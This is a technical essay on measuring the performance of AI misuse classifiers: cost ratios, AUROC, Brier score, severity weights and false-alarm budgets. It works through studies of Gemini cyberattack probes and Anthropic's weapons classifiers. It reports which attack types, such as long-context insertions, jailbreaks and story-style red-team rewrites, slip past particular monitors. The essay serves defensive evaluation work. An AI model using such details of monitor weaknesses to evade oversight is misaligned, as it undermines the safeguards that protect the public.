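Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which the Neyman-Pearson approach maximises, is simpler to interpret. The cost ratio affects it only through the choice of cap on the false-alarm rate, but that choice can determine which classifier scores better. If A and B have fixed thresholds, A does better under a cap of 0.5% but exceeds a cap of 0.05%.

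| Metric | Flag nothing | Classifier B | Classifier A | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.50% | Flag nothing |
| F1 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.037 | B |
| Average precision | 0.0001 | 0.086 | 0.018 | B |
| AUROC | 50% | 85.0% | 97.3% | A |
| Recall, capped at 0.5% false alarms | 0% | 70% | 95% | A |

Each of the three options scores best on at least one metric, and none of the results depends on the cost assigned to a miss. A reader who sees only one of these numbers therefore can't tell that the best option changes at miss costs of 7 and 180.

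Ranking metrics do have a proper use. Flores and colleagues recommend them when decisions compete for a fixed number of places, as patients compete for intensive-care beds. Suppose that a classifier must flag exactly K cases, and that P of all the cases are harmful. With the scaled costs, the total is

cK + (1 − c)P − harmful cases caught.

The first two terms are the same for every classifier, so the classifier that catches the most harmful cases is best at any cost ratio. Precision at K (the share of harmful cases among the K flagged) therefore ranks classifiers the same way as recall at K. If K varies, they recommend AUROC. Most automatic blocks don't compete for capacity in this way, since blocking one request doesn't reduce the capacity to block the next.

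### Covering a range of cost ratios

A cost curve, which Drummond and Holte described in 2006, shows every cost ratio at once. The horizontal axis combines the ratio with the base rate, and the vertical axis is a rescaled expected cost:

x = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

y = miss rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x).

Each classifier at a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The lowest line at any point marks the best choice. The value of x depends on the product of r and the odds of misuse, so a developer can read off the effect of being wrong about either one. For rare misuse, the plot needs a logarithmic x-axis. B becomes better than flagging nothing at x = 0.07%, and A becomes better than B at 1.8%, so both crossings fall in the leftmost 2% of a linear axis.

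People who want one number have to average over the cost ratios. Hand proposed the H-measure to fix the problem with AUROC. It averages R(c) with the same weights for every classifier and compares the result with the cost of using no classifier. He suggested weights proportional to c(1 − c), which peak where the two costs are equal. These weights are a poor choice for the invented traffic because about 96% of the weight falls on cost ratios below 7, where the best program flags nothing, and only 0.009% falls on ratios above 180.

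The Brier score is the mean of (y − s)², where s is the classifier's score and y is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. If a case has probability p of being harmful, the expected value is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest when s equals p. A developer therefore can't improve the Brier score by exaggerating or playing down the risk. Statisticians call a metric with this property a proper scoring rule.

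Up to a constant factor, the Brier score is also the average of R(c) with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 100%. This weights cost ratios unequally, and in the invented example about 88% of the weight goes to ratios below 7. When a classifier returns only scores of 0 and 100%, its Brier score equals its error rate, so the Brier score has the same fault as accuracy. A and B would then get 0.0050 and 0.00053, while a program that gives every exchange a score of 0 gets 0.0001, the best of the three.

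Log loss is another proper scoring rule:

log loss = −mean of [y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)].

Log loss gives equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the step from 10 to 100 counts as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. This suits problems where the cost of a miss is uncertain by orders of magnitude. But one harmful example can dominate a small test set. A harmful request with a score of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, about 20 times as much as one with a score of 50%, and a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite.

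Flores and colleagues remove the implausible cost ratios by clipping. The developer chooses a lowest threshold a and a highest threshold b, and moves any score outside this range to the nearer end. The clipped Brier score is then, again up to a constant,

[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a).

The second term removes the part of the error that even a perfect classifier would have after clipping. For cost ratios between 50 and 10,000, the thresholds run from about 0.01% to 1.96%. Scores of 30% and 99% therefore count the same, which is right because the developer would flag both cases at every ratio in the range. Truthful scores still get the best expected result. Outside the threshold range, other scores on the same side do equally well, so the clipped version doesn't reward precision that wouldn't change any decision.

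Flores and colleagues call equal weight on the thresholds "the least structured choice" once the ends are fixed, but in the invented example the choice of weighting decides which classifier wins. With equal weight on thresholds over ratios from 50 to 10,000, the average cost in a million exchanges, on the scale where the two costs add up to 1, is 34.6 for B and 54.2 for A. If the developer clips the log loss to the same range, the averages are 31.7 for B and 23.6 for A. Equal weight on thresholds puts 72% of the total weight on ratios between 50 and 180, where B is better, while the log version puts 24% there. The log version seems more reasonable for misuse, but a developer whose range includes a crossing should show the curve, since any average will hide the crossing.

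| Metric | Uses a stated cost ratio | Uses the base rate | Rewards truthful probabilities | Covers the plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-beta | No | Yes, if the test mix is realistic | No | No |
| AUROC | No | No | No | No, uses the classifier's own mixture |
| Average precision | No | Yes, if the test mix is realistic | No | No |
| Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Only through the cap | No | No | No |
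| Expected cost or net benefit at one ratio | Yes | Yes | Only around the threshold | No |
| Cost curve | Yes | Yes | No, if thresholds are tuned | Yes |
| H-measure | As fixed weights | Yes | No | Yes, but centred on equal costs |
| Brier score and log loss | As fixed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with implausible ratios |
| Clipped versions of these | As a range | Yes | Yes, within the range | Yes |

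With too few harmful examples, the comparison is imprecise whichever formula is used. Suppose a developer tests A and B on separate sets of 100 harmful exchanges and observes recalls of 95% and 70%. The difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Even if the false-alarm rates were known exactly, the true crossing could lie between about 130 and 300. With 1,000 harmful examples in each set, the range would narrow to about 160 to 206.

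### The dispute over the Brier score

In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argued that doctors should not use the Brier score to judge whether a test is useful. They compared tests and prediction models in four typical medical situations, such as a choice between a very sensitive test and a very specific one. They objected in particular that the Brier score's ranking of two tests can change inappropriately with the base rate.

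The ranking of classifiers should change somewhat with how common misuse is. At a cost ratio of 50, B has a lower error cost than A in the invented traffic, but A has the lower error cost if misuse becomes ten times as common. The more serious problem is that the Brier score gives most of its weight to thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues concede this but reply that clipping fixes it. They rebuilt the simulation, in which 20% of patients have the disease, with a million samples. The table shows some of their results. Lower Brier scores and higher net benefits are better.

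| Test or model | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score clipped to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

On the ordinary Brier score, the highly specific test is best and the highly sensitive one is worse than treating no one. The order reverses at a threshold of 5%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 19. The clipped score also ranks the sensitive test first, and its ranking of all eight options nearly matches the ranking by net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 5% but badly at 20%, and the clipped score takes both thresholds into account.

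In the simulation, a model that underestimates risk oddly has a slightly better Brier score than the well-calibrated model (0.15 against 0.17), although both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the two rank patients identically, a proper scoring rule can't produce this result, so the labels or the simulated data are worth checking. The general argument for clipping is mathematical and doesn't depend on this table.

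A second disagreement is over averaging net benefit across patients. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals π − R(c)/(1 − c), so either can be calculated from the other. But net benefit fixes the value of a correct treatment at 1 for every patient. If patients disagree about side effects, as prostate patients do, the value of treating a sick patient also differs between them. The Brier score keeps the loss from untreated disease constant and varies the loss from treatment, which makes averages over patients easier to interpret.

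This argument carries over only partly to misuse. The cost of blocking a biology student's question is fairly well understood, while the harm from a miss could vary by a factor of a thousand or more. A developer might therefore prefer to fix the cost of a false alarm at 1 and vary the cost of a miss. With ratios spread evenly from 50 to 10,000, A would cost about 30,000 on average and B about 151,000, because the highest ratios dominate the average. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their averages have a clear meaning only if the cost of a miss is constant across the range.

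*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population, and against a baseline that gives everyone the same probability. It also advises reporting confidence intervals and other measures, such as net benefit. The baseline is a useful check for misuse classifiers. If 0.01% of exchanges are misuse, a program that gives every exchange a probability of 0.01% has a Brier score of about 0.0001. A classifier with a Brier score of 0.001 may look excellent, but its score is ten times worse than the baseline's.

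### When the threshold is known

A classifier in use has one threshold, and its performance at other thresholds doesn't affect users. If the developer knows the threshold and the cost ratio behind it, expected cost or net benefit at that point is the right measure. Flores and colleagues also recommend net benefit for independent decisions at a fixed threshold. If an outside product returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the buyer can evaluate it only at the threshold it already uses.

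The ordinary Brier score averages over all thresholds, so choosing a model by it can mean rejecting the one that makes the best decisions at the thresholds used in practice. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. The recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, or cost ratios of about 59 down to 32. One model, which they had modified to work well near a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only the recommended range, the same model did best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662.

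The case for a single threshold is weaker during development, because a team often picks a classifier months before it fixes the threshold and may move the threshold later when complaints or attacks increase. Net benefit can also mislead because it uses the threshold both to sort cases and to set the cost ratio. If a safety classifier is badly calibrated, a threshold of 50% on its raw score doesn't reflect how the developer values a miss. The developer should then count the errors at the threshold in use and apply a separately chosen ratio.

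### What researchers and benchmarks report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUROC. The area under the precision-recall curve appeared in 27.7% of the CHIL papers, 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules.

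The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read the papers. They confirmed the broad pattern with a stronger model and checked a handful of papers by hand. The counts for accuracy and AUROC proved reliable, but it was sometimes a matter of judgement whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics in their own right. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but errors of this kind are very unlikely to reverse so large a gap.

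Recent work on safety classifiers follows similar practices. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report from Alibaba's security laboratory, lists among its headline results a safety model's F1 of 94.2% on a set of adversarial prompts. A model could get this score with 100% recall and 89% precision, or with 89% recall and 100% precision. On a balanced test set, the false-alarm rate would be about 12% in the first case and zero in the second. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the first model would therefore raise about 123,000 more false alarms per million exchanges than the second.

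*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 96.3% F1 and 96.1% accuracy for a system that judges whether AI agents behaved safely. It also introduces a benchmark with "strict" and "lenient" labels for ambiguous cases. Comparing results under the two sets of labels shows how much they depend on the definition of unsafe behaviour, but not how they would change if misses and false alarms were weighted differently, because both errors count equally under either set.

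More helpfully, Mariaccia and colleagues publish recall and false-alarm rates before combining them into one score. Recall on plain harmful prompts and recall on jailbreaks each get a weight of 1/4, and the share of harmless prompts let through gets 1/2. A classifier that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. A one-point rise in average recall raises the score as much as a one-point drop in the false-alarm rate, as in the Youden index, so the implied cost ratio of misses to false alarms is again 9,999 at a base rate of one in 10,000.

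GPT-4 came first with a score of 0.926, and DeepSeek V3 came fifth with 0.839. GPT-4 caught 86.7% of harmful prompts, averaged over the two kinds, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. DeepSeek caught 68.5%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If one in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, GPT-4 would catch about 18 more harmful exchanges per million and raise about 8,000 more false alarms. DeepSeek would therefore be the better choice if a miss counted less than about 440 times as much as a false alarm. This threshold is uncertain because it depends on a difference of about three prompts. Of the benchmark's 330 benign prompts, GPT-4 flagged about five and DeepSeek about two.

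## Choosing weights for severity and type of error

Severity weights scale the penalty for each miss by the harm it could do. A single cost ratio gives every miss the same penalty, even though an answer that helps someone spread a pathogen could do far more damage than one that helps someone deface a website.

### Weighting each miss

With severity weights, the miss rate becomes

weighted miss rate = total weight of the missed cases / total weight of all harmful cases.

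Suppose the 100 harmful exchanges in the invented traffic consist of 80 of low severity (weight 1), 18 of medium severity (weight 10) and 2 severe ones (weight 100). Their weights add up to 460, an average of 4.6 per exchange. If a low-severity miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, an average miss is as bad as 230 false alarms. This is above 180, the ratio at which classifier A overtakes classifier B.

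That conclusion assumes that the 25 extra exchanges A catches are typical. If all 25 are low severity, catching them is worth only 1,250 false alarms. A raises about 4,500 more false alarms than B, so B would then be the better classifier. Recall alone isn't enough to compare them because it doesn't show which harmful cases each classifier catches.

Severity also changes the rule for flagging a single case. With r_k for the cost ratio at severity level k and p_k for the probability that the case is harmful at that level, flagging is cheaper when

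sum of (r_k × p_k) > probability that the case is harmless.

In the example, the three ratios are 50, 500 and 5,000. A request with a 1% chance of being a low-severity attack, and otherwise harmless, gives 0.5 on the left and 0.99 on the right, so the developer should let it through. A request with a 0.1% chance of being a severe attack gives 5 on the left, so the developer should flag it, even though it is ten times less likely to be harmful. A classifier with one overall score can't distinguish a small chance of a severe attack from a small chance of a minor one. A developer can instead train a separate classifier for each kind of harm and give each its own threshold, about 2%, 0.2% and 0.02% in this example.

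### Why grades cannot be averaged

Most published severity scales only put cases in order. A case graded 4 is worse than one graded 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Two sets of weights can therefore both respect the order of the grades and still rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier misses a case of grade 5 and a case of grade 1, while another misses cases of grades 4 and 3. If the grades themselves are the weights, the first classifier looks better, because its misses average 3.0 and the second's average 3.5. If a grade 1 case counts as one unit of harm and each higher grade counts ten times as much as the one below, the second classifier looks better, because its misses add up to 1,100 units and the first's add up to 10,001.

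Some comparisons don't need exact weights. If one classifier misses no more cases than another at grade 5, no more at grades 4 and 5 together, and so on down the scale, it does at least as well on misses under any weights that rise with the grade. A developer should check for this before choosing weights.

The scales themselves also differ. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 20 automatic methods of judging whether a model's answer is harmful. Some return yes or no, some one of five levels, and others a number from 1 to 10. To compare methods with different scales, the researchers tested only whether each one ranked harmful answers above harmless ones for the same prompt. The best existing method scored 0.823 out of 1. Surprisingly, two old measures of word overlap with a reference answer, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than language models acting as judges,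 which tended to overrate answers that agreed to a harmful request but contained nothing useful. Ranking is enough for comparing judges, but a weighted miss rate also requires knowing how much worse one answer is than another.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, went further and calculated an expected harm for twelve commercial models. They sent each model 200 questions on biology and chemistry. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer that was not a refusal or empty, giving up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of carrying out, access to the resources needed, and innovation, meaning how far the answer goes beyond public sources. The score is

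expected harm = share of questions answered × average severity of the answers.

Expected harm is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the average severity of its answers, which has the same form as a miss rate multiplied by the average severity of the misses. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question with an average severity of 69.60, so its expected harm was also 69.60. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 89.5% with an average severity of 77.07, which gives 68.98, so the two models look almost equally dangerous on this measure.

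Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a true expectation only if harm rises in proportion to the points. This is hard to believe given their own scale, which gives a component 10 points for textbook-level information and 25 for operational detail. If harm were proportional, two and a half textbook-level answers would do as much harm as one complete working protocol. If harm instead doubled with every ten points, and each answer had its model's average score, DeepSeek V4 Pro would do about 50% more harm than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

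The severity grades also had little influence on the result. Average severity ranged only from 69.33 to 77.96 across the twelve models, while the share of questions left unanswered ranged from 0% to 23%. The ranking by expected harm therefore followed the unanswered share closely (rank correlation of −0.92) and was almost unrelated to severity (−0.16). If a developer multiplies a miss rate by severity grades this close together, the weights have almost no effect.

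The score also depends on how researchers count empty replies. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected harm, 58.27, but it openly refused only 3.5% of the questions. Another 19.5% came back empty, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter outside the model. The 58.27 therefore describes the service people use, filter included. Counting the empty replies as answers of average severity gives an estimate of 73.02 for the model without the filter. That estimate may be too low, since a good filter would block the worst answers first.

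### The rarest cases decide the score

Test sets contain few severe cases because they are hard to collect and risky to write down. The weights therefore give a small number of cases a large influence on the score. The table shows a hypothetical example, with a test set of 1,000 harmful cases and the misses of two classifiers, C and D.

| | Low | Medium | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 800 | 180 | 20 | 1,000 |
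| Weight per case | 1 | 10 | 100 | |
| Share of total weight | 17.4% | 39.1% | 43.5% | 100% |
| Misses by C | 40 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| Misses by D | 80 | 27 | 0 | 107 |
| Weight missed by C | 40 | 180 | 200 | 420 |
| Weight missed by D | 80 | 270 | 0 | 350 |

The severe cases are 2% of the test set but carry 43% of the weight. D misses far more cases than C but has the lower weighted miss rate, 7.6% against 9.1%. If D had missed a single severe case, its weighted total would have been 450, and C would have had the better score.

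C missed 2 of the 20 severe cases, or 10%, and the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate at this level runs from about 1% to 32%. D missed none, and its interval runs from 0% to about 17%. Even if C's miss rates at the other two levels were known exactly, its weighted miss rate could be from about 5% to 19%. The test can't show which classifier is better at catching severe attacks, although that is what decides the weighted score.

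A rough way to measure the loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

The effective sample size here is 4,600² / 218,800, or about 97, assuming similar miss rates at each severity level. The weighted score from 1,000 test cases is therefore about as precise as an unweighted score from 97.

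The remedy is to collect more severe cases and fewer mild ones. If the total stays at 1,000 and miss rates are similar across levels, the best split gives each level a share of the cases equal to its share of the weight, or about 174 low, 391 medium and 435 severe cases. At a true miss rate of 10%, this split reduces the standard error of the weighted miss rate from about 3 percentage points to about 1. The developer must then multiply the miss rate at each level by that level's original share of the weight, because applying the weights of 1, 10 and 100 to the new counts would raise the severe share from 43% to about 91%.

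Near-copies reduce the precision further. Jin and colleagues checked their 200 questions for overlap and counted only 162 as effectively distinct. One source contributed 66 questions that fell into 28 groups. A developer might learn little more from twenty severe test cases written as variations on five attacks than from five cases.

*Harm-Asymmetric Selective Moderation*, by Mathur, Chakraborty and colleagues, gives a small example from cyberbullying moderation. It sorts posts into five categories and gives errors a weight of 3 for revenge porn and cyberstalking, 2 for doxing (publishing someone's private details) and sexual harassment, and 1 for slut-shaming. The score counts only errors that no human reviewer would see. Stricter confidence requirements for the worse categories cut the score by 61% compared with one shared threshold.

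On the test set of 380 posts, the total fell from 18 weighted points to 7, and three wrongly sorted posts accounted for all 7. Much of the reduction came from sending 41% of posts to human reviewers instead of 13%. Compared with the best shared threshold at the same amount of human review, the improvement was 12.6%, or one point, the weight of a single error in the mildest category.

### Separate results and floors

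Developers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the miss rate at each level, with its confidence interval and the number of cases, beside any weighted total. A reader who disagrees with weights of 1, 10 and 100 can then apply others. Weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, for example, would give the severe cases in the invented test set 91% of the total and increase D's lead over C.

A floor is a minimum recall for the worst level, which the classifier must reach however well it does on the other levels. With a floor, the developer doesn't have to decide how many mild misses one severe miss is worth. In the weighted total, C could make up for one severe miss by catching 10 more medium cases, but a floor rules out that trade.

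A recall floor for severe cases is useful only if the test set is large enough to check it. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a classifier must catch 59 out of 59 independent severe cases. For a floor of 99%, it must catch 299 out of 299. Catching all 20 severe cases in the invented test set would show only that recall is above about 86%. Small tests also reject good classifiers. A classifier with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59 cases. Larger tests that allow a few misses are less likely to reject good classifiers, but they require a larger number of severe cases.

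Kramár and colleagues used something like a set of floors when they began searching for better classifiers of cyberattack requests. They multiplied each error rate by a weight, 200 for false alarms on short everyday prompts and 4 for misses, and scored a classifier by the largest result. Under this rule, a 0.2% false-alarm rate is as bad as a 10% miss rate, and lowering one error rate doesn't improve the score while the other is larger after weighting. They later switched to a weighted average, which lets an improvement in one error rate offset a worsening in the other.

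### Disagreement over severity

A weighted score also depends on who assigns the grades. If one labeller calls a case medium (weight 10) and another calls it severe (weight 100), averaging their weights gives 55. Averaging their grades first gives a weight of about 32, because the weight rises tenfold between the two grades and half of that step multiplies it by about 3.2. Averaging the weights is right if each labeller is equally likely to be correct, because expected harm is an average of harms. Grading errors matter most at the top of the scale. If 9 of the 180 medium cases in the invented test set were really severe, the severe share of the weight would rise from 43% to 54%.

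Three specialists in chemical and biological safety graded 50 of the answers in Jin and colleagues' study. They agreed well overall, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least about innovation, where two experts gave averages of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25 and the third gave 9.8. This is worrying because an answer that repeats public information adds little harm, however complete it is, so innovation is the component closest to the harm caused by a miss.

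The automatic judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them 18.4 points higher on average. The median gap was 31.7 points for answers that most experts considered safe, but only 2.3 points for those they considered unsafe. The judge therefore scored mild and dangerous answers closer together than the experts did, which helps to explain the narrow range of average severity. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers from other GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five alternative judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other companies' models. This bias is large because all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of each other.

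Labellers can also disagree because they know different things about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate health and financial advice on a seven-point safety scale, first without information about the user and then with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding a few facts about the user to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

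Something similar probably applies to misuse. Instructions for growing a virus are routine in a vaccine laboratory but dangerous in other hands, and a labeller who sees only the text must grade some mixture of the two cases. To check whether disagreement between labellers matters, a developer could borrow the idea of strict and lenient labels from Luo and colleagues and calculate the weighted miss rate twice, first using the most severe grade any labeller gave and then the mildest. If the same classifier performs best both times, the disagreement does not affect the choice.

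### How Google DeepMind weighted its cyberattack probes

A study by Kramár and colleagues shows how weights for types of error work in practice. They wanted to detect prompts in which users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Running a second language model on every prompt could double the computing cost, so they trained probes, which are small classifiers whose input is the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Gemini produces these numbers anyway, so a probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much to run as a language model classifier.

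The listed training data consist of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. The tests were deliberately different from the training data. Some test prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments), with an attack inserted at the start, at the end or near the end. Others were attack prompts modified with known jailbreaks. For the automated red-team set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, and a rewrite counted as a success only if it got past the classifier and drew an answer at least as harmful as one from a Gemini version without safety training.

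There were also two sets of harmless lookalikes and two sets of ordinary traffic. The weights were 5 for misses, 2 for false alarms on lookalikes and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points. For each trained probe, they chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate validation set, then kept the probe of each type that did best on that set.

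According to their overview of the data, this validation set contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. If so, the weight of 2 for lookalikes had no effect on any threshold and affected only the final test scores, which use all nine sets.

### What weights on rates imply

Weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms look like a preference for avoiding false alarms, but as the slope calculation earlier showed, they value one miss at about 1,000 false alarms at a base rate of one in 10,000. The general formula follows from the expected cost, which multiplies the miss rate by base rate × C_miss and the false-alarm rate by (1 − base rate) × C_FA. The weights must be proportional to these two products, so

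C_miss / C_FA = (weight on miss rate / weight on false-alarm rate) × (1 − base rate) / base rate.

With weights of 5 and 50, the two costs would be equal only if one in 11 prompts were an attack. The result depends heavily on the base rate of attacks on Gemini, which Kramár and colleagues don't publish.

| Base rate | Ratio implied by 5 to 50 | Ratio implied by 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 | about 2 |
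| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | about 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |

A developer who starts from a cost ratio can use the formula in reverse to find the weights. For a cost ratio of 180 and a base rate of one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate should get about 56 times the weight of the miss rate.

The same reasoning applies to lookalikes, which Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 2, against 50 for ordinary prompts. If lookalikes made up one in 1,000 harmless prompts, a false alarm on a lookalike would count as much as about 40 false alarms on ordinary prompts, despite the lower weight and even though Kramár and colleagues regard an occasional false alarm on lookalikes as acceptable. The two kinds of false alarm would count equally only if lookalikes made up about 4% of harmless prompts.

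### Results for the probes

The table shows error rates for the two prompted Gemini models, the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, and a simple linear probe.

| Test set | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 50 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary, long | 50 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.23% | 0.5% |
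| Lookalikes, short | 2 | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Lookalikes, several turns | 2 | 19.67% | 13.11% | 11.48% | 8.20% |
| Attacks, short | 5 | 8.58% | 16.01% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Attacks, long | 5 | 6.06% | 13.42% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Attacks, several turns | 5 | 13.51% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks | 5 | 8.74% | 10.64% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Automated red-team prompts | 5 | 20.65% | 33.87% | 42.46% | 47.56% |
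| Published weighted error | | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens, and a short attack barely changes the average when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, and it missed only 3% of these attacks. It came close to the language models overall without any training on long prompts. In another of the researchers' experiments, including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

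No classifier was best on every set. The selected probe beat Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks but missed twice as many red-team prompts. A single weighted error hides this pattern. Weighting the five attack sets equally is also a judgement. The listed sizes are 17,108 prompts for the jailbreak set and 431 for the red-team set, so one missed red-team prompt counts as much as about 40 missed jailbreaks. The score also doesn't distinguish a request that could disable a hospital from one that could deface a website.

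The researchers then combined the selected probe with Flash in a cascade, where the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the uncertain ones. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. About 8% of prompts went to Flash according to the main results, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers used the test data to find the best setting. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

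### Changing one weight

In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the resulting miss rates were extremely high, and they published both sets of results. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the change meant that one miss counted as much as about 1,000 false alarms, up from about 200.

With weights of 5, 2 and 50, Flash ranks first out of 16 classifiers, with a weighted error of 2.04%. With weights of 1, 2 and 50, it falls to eighth out of 15, with 1.32%. The leader is then a version of the selected probe with twice as many components, with 0.87%. The following table shows this probe's results under both weightings.

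| Error rate of the leading probe | Weights 5, 2, 50 | Weights 1, 2, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.11% |
| False alarms, short lookalikes | 8.72% | 4.03% |
| Misses, short attacks | 11.37% | 17.63% |
| Misses, long attacks | 5.19% | 14.72% |
| Misses, automated red-team prompts | 50.58% | 69.84% |

The classifier that ranks first under the second weighting misses about 70% of the red-team prompts. The probes' thresholds changed to suit the new weights, but Flash is a prompted model that returns only a yes or a no, so it has no threshold to adjust and its error rates are the same in both rankings.

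Applying the stated weights to the published error rates doesn't give the published totals. For Flash's nine rates, weights of 5, 2 and 50 give about 3.14% instead of 2.04%, and weights of 1, 2 and 50 give about 1.60% instead of 1.32%. The totals do fit if each miss rate has two-fifths of its stated weight, as though the five attack sets shared the weight of two. This might be a deliberate correction for having only two sets of ordinary traffic, but the paper doesn't mention it. The ratios of about 1,000 and 200 given above include this correction, and without it the ratios for the five attack sets together would be about 2,500 and 500.

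The difference affects the ranking. On the plain reading, Flash still comes first with weights of 5, 2 and 50. With weights of 1, 2 and 50, Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first and Flash would be third, just behind one of the probes.

The lookalikes also had more influence than their small weight suggests. Flash flagged so many of them that they account for about half of its 1.32%. Without the two lookalike sets, the weights that reproduce the published totals would put Flash second, behind Pro. The multi-turn lookalike set seems to be very small. The paper doesn't list its size, but the published rates for it are all multiples of 1/61. If the set held 61 conversations, Flash flagged 12 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate on that set is about 11% to 32%.

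## Holding false alarms to a fixed budget

A developer who can't or won't say how bad a miss is can instead set a false-alarm budget, the cap on the false-alarm rate described earlier. For example, the developer might decide that users will tolerate one wrong refusal in 1,000 exchanges.

To apply the budget, the developer runs the classifier on a sample of ordinary traffic and sorts the scores. For a budget α, the threshold is

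τ = the score that a share α of ordinary exchanges exceed.

With 100,000 harmless exchanges and a budget of 0.1%, 100 exchanges may score above the threshold, so the developer sets it at the 101st-highest score. The developer then runs the classifier at this threshold on harmful test cases, or pays people to attack it, and measures what gets through. The developer may have trained the classifier on harmful examples, but doesn't use them to set the threshold.

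Statisticians often cap misses instead of false alarms. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, defines its classes so that the cap applies to errors in the rare class, which for misuse would be misses. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) calculates a threshold from images of fires alone, so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%, and accepts whatever false-alarm rate results. This works for fires because their appearance doesn't depend on the detector, whereas people who misuse AI change their behavior to avoid detection.

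### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues used a fixed false-alarm budget to build and compare four versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. One version had separate classifiers for the input and the output, and another had a single classifier for the whole exchange. They set both versions' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

The third system was the cascade that passed about 10% of traffic to its second stage. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own red-team data, since a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. A flag in the second stage means a refusal, so they limited false alarms there by setting a threshold that would flag 0.1% of WildChat if the stage were used alone. Since the system refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, it refuses at most 0.1% of WildChat.

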